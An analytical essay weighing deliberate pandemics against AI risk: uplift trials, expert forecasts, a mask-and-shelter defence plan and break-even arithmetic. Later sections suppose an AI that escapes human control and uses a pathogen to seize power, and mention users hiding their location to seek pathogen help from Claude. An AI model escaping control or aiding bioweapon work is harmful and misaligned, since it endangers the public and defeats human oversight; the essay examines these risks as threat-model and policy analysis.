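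Esvelt calls the problem "totally solvable", and Snyder-Beattie's team has a similar plan. Neither scenario necessarily ends in extinction. Esvelt warns of billions of deaths and of civilisation being set back "by at least a century", which would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one if civilisation recovered. In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, he wrote that the collapse of societies was not inevitable "or even especially likely", but argued that the world should not tolerate even a tiny chance of it. A reader could accept his whole argument and still agree with the superforecasters who put the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen at 0.01%.

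### What does AI add?

In 2023, Esvelt worried that chatbots would give more people access to existing pathogens. In a class he taught, students with no scientific training spent an hour with chatbots and came away with a list of candidate viruses and advice on obtaining them. The exercise showed that the information was easy to find, but the students did no laboratory work, so it did not show whether they could have used it. Esvelt also worried that AI would eventually match human scientists at devising pathogens worse than natural ones. This second worry matters more to his argument because he did not think any known virus was a good candidate.

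Esvelt (2025), in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, looked for early signs of that ability. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) He asked 12 biologists to predict what would happen if someone released mirror bacteria, before he and other scientists had published their warning about them. Biologists who used one of Anthropic's models did no better than those who had only a web search. The model reasoned correctly when it was guided by an expert who already understood the danger, but a smaller model failed even with that guidance. Esvelt suggested that later models might reveal new dangers to experts who did not know what to look for, and eventually to amateurs. A study of 12 people and one danger can't establish such a progression. Esvelt also has a stake in the subject because he co-founded SecureBio, a non-profit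 that tests AI models for biological risks.

By August 2026 AI could design working viruses, though only ones that infect bacteria. Zimmer (2026) reported in *The New York Times* that scientists at the Arc Institute had trained an AI model on natural DNA and used it to write new viral genomes. In GBH's *AI-generated biological viruses?* (2026), Esvelt said that the 16 resulting viruses were more than 90% identical to natural ones and could not infect people. The researchers had also left viruses that infect animals and plants out of the training data. But the model is public, so others could train it further. Esvelt saw the work as a step towards a world in which people can cause pandemics "at will". In the podcast episode *The Real Risk of AI-Designed Viruses*, Kaelber and Wiley (2026) describe the danger as real but not civilisation-ending. Kaelber is a virologist whose laboratory designs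 viruses.

### Can instructions replace laboratory skill?

Critics of Esvelt usually object that making a virus takes tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to learn from written instructions. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, called it a myth that new techniques have made the work easy for terrorists, since it still depends on experience, teamwork and a well-equipped laboratory. If they are right, far fewer than 30,000 people could make a virus alone, and a chatbot's advice would not help the rest much.

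Esvelt replies that his critics are thinking of research, in which most experiments fail. Working out a method for a new virus is hard, but following a finished method is much easier, especially if it was written for outsiders. He asked one of his graduate students, who had never done virology, to design a viral component for her own research from published instructions, and she managed it without his help. But she was at MIT and had a couple of years of related laboratory experience, and Esvelt concedes that one of the basic skills is very hard to pick up without training.

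AI could weaken the objection if it can coach people through practical work. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio argues that getting everything in one reply is very different from searching for the pieces and probably failing. He is answering early sceptics, who thought chatbots offered nothing a search engine did not. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) supports him for work done at a computer, reporting that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet.

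The results from a real laboratory were very different. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or only the internet for tasks that resemble parts of making a virus. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in the skill that Esvelt had called hard to learn alone, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet-only group, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Combining results across tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

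Mid-2025 models therefore did not turn novices into capable virologists, although they may have helped a little. Later models might help much more. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, cite SecureBio's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as evidence that AI now beats experts on tests of laboratory troubleshooting. Such scores don't show whether current models would help novices more, because models already did well on biology tests in mid-2025 and the novices still gained little. Answering that question would take a new trial with current models.

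A new trial should also include people with some training. Richard Moulange, a contributor to the *International AI Safety Report*, told Robert Wiblin in January 2026 that the field had worried too much about novices and that the real danger came from "mid-tier actors". Someone with Endo's education might gain more from AI than a beginner who can't yet use the equipment.

### How likely is an AI-enabled pandemic?

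The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters on this question for *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The median expert estimated a 0.3% annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most of the experts did not expect AI to do this before 2030, but SecureBio's results suggested that a model had already done it by early 2025. The experts thought that compulsory screening of DNA orders and stronger safeguards on AI models would bring the risk back down to 0.4%.

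Moulange put the chance of an AI-enabled pandemic at 1% to 2% a year. If that rate held for a decade, the chance of at least one would be about 10% to 18%.

| Source | What the figure covers | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Esvelt's interview with 80,000 Hours, 2023 | A natural pandemic that kills over a million people | 3% |
| Same | A trained person who wants to cause a pandemic | 2% (95% range: 0.05% to 11%) |
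| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2025 | A human-caused epidemic that kills over 100,000 people | 0.3% |
| Same | The same, if AI matches top virologists on the test | 1.5% |
| Moulange, speaking to Wiblin, 2026 | An AI-enabled pandemic | 1% to 2% |

Three of these figures are close to 2%, but they measure different things. Esvelt counted people who might try, while the institute's experts forecast epidemics that could be far smaller than Covid-19. None of the figures is an estimate of the risk of civilisational collapse, let alone extinction. The experts' fivefold increase also depends on a test score, and the trial by Hong and colleagues, published later, gives reason to doubt that good scores lead to success in the laboratory.

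Some people are already asking AI for this kind of help. Kaelber (2026) notes in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its Claude models to help enhance pathogens or toxins. Hiding a location is a reason for suspicion, but it does not prove that someone is planning an attack.

Anthropic judges its models against two thresholds, which correspond closely to Esvelt's two worries. The lower one concerns help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and the higher one concerns new kinds. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would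 give any warning before a sudden jump in ability. Such a jump could remove the main reason Esvelt gave in 2023 for not being very worried, which was that nobody publicly knew of a good candidate.

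## Should biosecurity rank level with AI, or above it?

Esvelt has not publicly ranked deliberate pandemics against an AI takeover, but others in biosecurity who have compared the two mostly accept that AI is the larger risk. They argue that an extra person can still do more good in biosecurity, because very few people work on the worst cases and the work is unusually concrete. That is plausible for many generalists and engineers, but there is too little evidence to show that it holds for the two fields as a whole. The case for making both top public priorities is much stronger, and it does not require deciding which matters more.

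### Who holds which view?

No prominent biosecurity researcher appears to have argued that engineered pandemics are a larger existential risk than AI. When Murphy (2021) argued in *People in bunkers, "sardines" and why biorisks may be overrated* that survivors in bunkers and submarines make biology a lower priority, Snyder-Beattie replied that AI was indeed "substantially more important", at least for someone who cares only about the long-term future. The closest thing to support for ranking biology first is the 2008 survey, whose participants thought an engineered pandemic was more likely than AI to kill a billion people, though a catastrophe of that size would not necessarily be existential.

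Snyder-Beattie bases his case for biosecurity on where effort does the most good. In 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that he did not think AI was more than ten times as important as biology. He also called biology very tractable and extremely neglected, with fewer than 100 people working full-time on strategies that would cover the worst cases. This fits with what he said in 2021, since a less important problem can still be the better place for the next person to work. But the ten-times limit holds only at the top of his own range for biological risk. His hypothetical 30% risk from AI is ten times a biological risk of 3% and thirty times a risk of 1%.

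In *Ajeya's Quick takes*, his colleague Ajeya Cotra (2025) advised a number of generalists in AI safety and policy, people good at operations, analysis, writing and getting things done, to consider moving to biosecurity. She put existential risk at 20% to 30% from AI and 1% to 3% from biology, but thought biosecurity had far more straightforward work that could make a real difference. She thought the move would particularly suit engineers, physical scientists and people who found it hard to tell whether their AI work was helping. Cotra added that biosecurity was not her field and that she had largely taken the biological figures from Snyder-Beattie, so her estimate is not independent support for his.

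Many more people think that both risks are among the world's top priorities. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* calls pandemic risk one of the most pressing problems in the world, and Snyder-Beattie's team calls preventing such catastrophes a "top priority for humanity" in *The four pillars*. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other large-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement does not rank these risks. Its signatories wanted governments to take AI as seriously as threats they already recognised. People choosing a career usually have to pick one risk to work on, though governments can fund work on both.

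### The break-even point

If an AI takeover and a biological catastrophe would cost humanity the same future, the value of that future cancels out of the comparison. We then don't need the 2017 paper's enormous count of future life-years. An extra unit of effort does more good in biosecurity if:

share of biological risk removed / share of AI risk removed > AI risk / biological risk

If AI risk is 30% and biological risk is 1% to 3%, biosecurity work must remove 10 to 30 times as large a share of its risk as AI work does to rank level with it. Cotra's full ranges give a ratio of about 7 to 30, and Ord's estimates give only 3. Thorstad considers biological estimates of 1% to 3.3% too high. If the true figure were 0.1% and AI stayed at 30%, the break-even ratio would be 300. Thorstad also objected under Cotra's post that he had struggled to get anyone to tell him what the biological threat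 was. Snyder-Beattie answered with mirror bacteria, which he considers an existential risk if the world is unprepared.

Neglectedness alone might supply a ratio of 10 or more. Suppose that each doubling of the workforce removes the same share of a risk. One extra person then removes a share proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of people already working on it. Chris Bakerlee, who works on Snyder-Beattie's team, counts about 160 people working full-time on existential biological risk in *10 big projects for reducing bio x-risk*. The risk researcher David Manheim put the AI safety workforce at no more than a few thousand when the EU's AI Act was new. If it were 3,000:

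3,000 / 160 ≈ 19

That is in the middle of the break-even range. With 1,000 people in AI safety, the ratio would be only about 6. The calculation also assumes that a doubling achieves as much in one field as in the other, and nobody knows whether it does.

The answer also depends on who counts as working on the problem. The United States alone will spend an estimated $27 billion on biodefence in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Gregory Lewis guessed in 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks* that existing biosecurity spending was equivalent to about $1 billion a year of well-targeted work. AI safety was getting tens of millions, so he considered biosecurity less neglected. Snyder-Beattie thinks little of the wider effort is aimed at the worst cases. For example, he knew of nobody working full-time on how people could protect ordinary buildings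 in an emergency. Scharfman and Strahle expect large new donations for biosecurity, which would make capable people scarcer than money and strengthen Cotra's advice to switch.

### Can the four pillars deliver enough?

Snyder-Beattie's plan has four parts: protective equipment, protected buildings, early detection and medical countermeasures. The first three are meant to keep essential workers alive and services running while scientists develop drugs or vaccines. This order makes sense because even a vaccine developed within 100 days, the international target, may come too late. Snyder-Beattie noted that the Omicron variant of Covid-19 infected about 80% of China's population in six weeks. *The four pillars* estimates that the first three parts could be ready by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion.

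If the plan halves a risk of 1% to 3%, as Snyder-Beattie's team thinks it could, it removes 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. To match that, the same people and money would have to remove 1.7% to 5% of a 30% risk from AI (0.5/30 to 1.5/30). That may be possible, but Cotra argues that AI safety has fewer projects with such a clear route to reducing the risk, especially outside technical research.

The claim to halve the risk is a judgement, and much of the plan is untested. Masks are the best-supported part. A reusable rubber-like respirator filters out about 99% of particles, a hundredfold reduction. If two people both wear one that also filters the air they breathe out, the reduction is ten-thousandfold, which the team thinks might stop even the most contagious disease from spreading between them. Snyder-Beattie admitted that he had never worn one for a full working week. The plan allows less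 than $500 million for 30 million masks, or under $17 each. They cost about $50 when he spoke, though he was fairly confident of getting the price down to $10.

Protected buildings are further from being ready. They matter most if a pathogen persists outdoors, as mirror bacteria might, because people have to take off their masks to eat and sleep. Bakerlee's colleagues sealed a room with tape and towels and cut levels of the hardest-to-filter particles about thirtyfold. The goal is a thousandfold reduction that untrained households can maintain for a week. Disinfecting vapours have cut airborne pathogens ten-thousandfold under good conditions, but Snyder-Beattie expects a reduction closer to thirtyfold in a building with ordinary air flow.

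Detection also needs to improve. Snyder-Beattie expected that by the end of 2025 the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a wastewater project, could detect a new pathogen before 1% of a population had caught it. The plan aims for 0.1%. If infections doubled every three days, they would grow about a thousandfold in a month, so detection at 0.1% would give roughly a month's warning before almost everyone was infected. But detecting a pathogen at 0.1% instead of 1% takes about ten times as much sequencing.

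Attackers also have a large cost advantage. The United States spent over $1 billion on enough vaccine against one disease to cover its population, while Snyder-Beattie estimated that making a virus of that kind might cost $100,000 to $1 million. The defender pays 1,000 to 10,000 times as much. Stockpiling 30 million masks for $300 million still costs 300 to 3,000 times as much as the attack, but the masks work against many airborne pathogens and last about 20 years.

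Snyder-Beattie also distinguishes the cost of defence from whether defence can work at all. Before missile defence, a country could do almost nothing to stop a nuclear strike, however much it spent, whereas walls and filters do stop pathogens. Carl Shulman's *Envisioning a world immune to global catastrophic biological risks* (2020) describes a future in which sequencing, physical barriers and sterilisation could contain any new disease. Snyder-Beattie long assumed that only the wealth created by advanced AI could pay for this. He now thinks existing masks and filters might protect a household even from mirror bacteria, although protecting a whole society is much harder.

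The plan is therefore a good reason to believe that biosecurity is tractable, but not that it can halve every kind of existential biological risk. The plan is most convincing for a disease that spreads only from person to person. Snyder-Beattie concedes that it would work poorly if a nuclear war destroyed infrastructure first, or if a hostile AI combined pathogens with drones and cyberattacks.

### The case for AI first

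Eli Lifland, an AI forecaster, objected to Cotra's comparison because it counts only the chance of existential catastrophe. AI could also make the long-term future much better or worse in other ways, for instance by letting a small group seize power or by causing suffering on a huge scale. Lifland also argued that, as a general rule, people should work on whatever will most determine the future, particularly if it may arrive soon. If he is right, work on AI can do good that the break-even formula leaves out, because the formula treats every future in which humanity survives as equally valuable.

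Cotra agreed that people who care about these wider effects and are well suited to work on them have a much stronger reason to choose AI. But she said that most generalists in the field work on takeover or more ordinary misuse, which are fairly comparable with biological risk. She also said that Snyder-Beattie's figures already account for the early arrival of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Her reply is persuasive as career advice for those generalists, but it does not show that biosecurity should get more effort than AI overall.

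Manheim gives a different reason to take AI more seriously. Pathogens have to attack human bodies, which researchers understand fairly well and which change very little, while AI could also attack computer systems, infrastructure, economies and governments. This is a good argument that AI is the larger risk. It is less clear what it implies about where to work, because a danger that can come from many directions is also harder to defend against. Masks and filters are promising because a pathogen has few ways into the body. Manheim also points out that disease control already has treaties, reporting rules and large budgets, while AI has few equivalents, which is a better argument for putting extra effort into AI.

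If superintelligence arrives within a few years, biosecurity projects that take a decade will come too late. Some people go further and argue that biosecurity is pointless, because a friendly superintelligence would design better defences and a hostile one would overcome anything we had prepared.

Snyder-Beattie thinks this overlooks the cases in between. Even a friendly AI would need time and factories to produce masks for millions of people, while a hostile one might design pathogens much faster. An AI that escaped human control while still too weak to be sure of winning might also gamble on a biological attack before rival laboratories built something more powerful. Stockpiled masks could make that attack fail or deter it. This is a reasonable argument for preparing quickly, but it matters only if there is a period when AI can make such weapons but can't win without them. Nobody knows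 whether there will be such a period or how long it would last.

### One catastrophe under two headings

An AI that releases a pathogen to seize power causes both a biological catastrophe and an AI takeover. A pandemic that people cause deliberately with AI's help can also be counted as either kind of risk. These cases may make up much of the total risk. In *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I*, Snyder-Beattie writes that even exotic pathogens now seem unlikely to cause extinction directly. He thinks most existential biological risk probably comes from indirect routes, such as an AI takeover or a collapse from which industrial civilisation cannot recover. In *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, he adds that AI systems acting on their own might be a larger source of biological risk than all human attackers and accidents.

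Cotra guessed that his 1% to 3% includes people who use AI to make pathogens but excludes AI systems that use pathogens in a takeover. To see how much this matters, take some made-up numbers. Suppose there is a 30% chance of an AI takeover, and a fifth of takeovers (6 percentage points) would involve a pathogen. Suppose also that there is a 2% chance that people cause an existential biological catastrophe, and that AI helps them substantially in half of those cases (1 point).

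| How to divide the risks | Biology | AI | AI risk / biological risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| By attacker: all takeovers count as AI, everything people do with pathogens as biology | 2% | 30% | 15 |
| By weapon: everything that involves a pathogen counts as biology | 8% | 24% | 3 |
| By AI's role: takeovers and AI-enabled pandemics both count as AI | 1% | 31% | 31 |

Every row totals 32%, but adding biology's 8% from one row to AI's 31% from another gives 39%, because that counts seven percentage points twice.

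Counting AI takeovers that involve pathogens as an AI risk or a biological risk changes the ranking, but not how much any project reduces the total risk. Suppose masks halved the biological risk from people, removing 1 point, and prevented one in ten of the takeovers that involve pathogens, removing another 0.6. If we divided the risks by attacker and credited masks only with reducing the risk from people, we would miss more than a third of their benefit. That is why Cotra said her comparison was somewhat biased towards AI. The bias may be small, since an AI that could not win with a pathogen might try something else. AI safety work can also reduce both risks, for instance by stopping models from helping people make weapons.

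### If people alive today matter most

Someone who cares mainly about people alive today has less reason to treat extinction as uniquely bad. Killing everyone is then about eight times as bad as killing a billion people, not millions of times worse. Smaller catastrophes therefore count for much more, and the 2008 survey suggests that this favours biology. Its participants gave engineered pandemics a 10% chance of killing at least a billion people and a 2% chance of causing extinction, which leaves 8% for catastrophes in between:

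8% × 1 billion = 80 million expected deaths

That is equivalent to a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people. Adding it raises Snyder-Beattie's range for biological risk to 2–4% and lowers the break-even ratio from 10–30 to 7.5–15. The AI figure stays the same, because participants gave AI the same 5% chance of killing a billion people as of causing extinction. These guesses are old and very rough, but they show why Snyder-Beattie limited his 2021 statement to people who care only about the long-term future. For someone who counts only deaths, the ratio would fall further if an AI takeover left most people alive.

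Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Simplify EA pitches to "holy shit, x-risk"* that people don't need to value future generations to take the risks from AI and biology seriously. He thinks a 1% chance of existential catastrophe from AI and a 0.1% chance from biology within his lifetime would be enough under most reasonable moral views. Biological defences could also be useful much sooner. Snyder-Beattie cited an estimate by the Center for Global Development, a think tank, of about a 50% chance of another pandemic at least as bad as Covid-19 within 25 years. A stockpile of masks would save lives in such a pandemic even if civilisation were never at risk.
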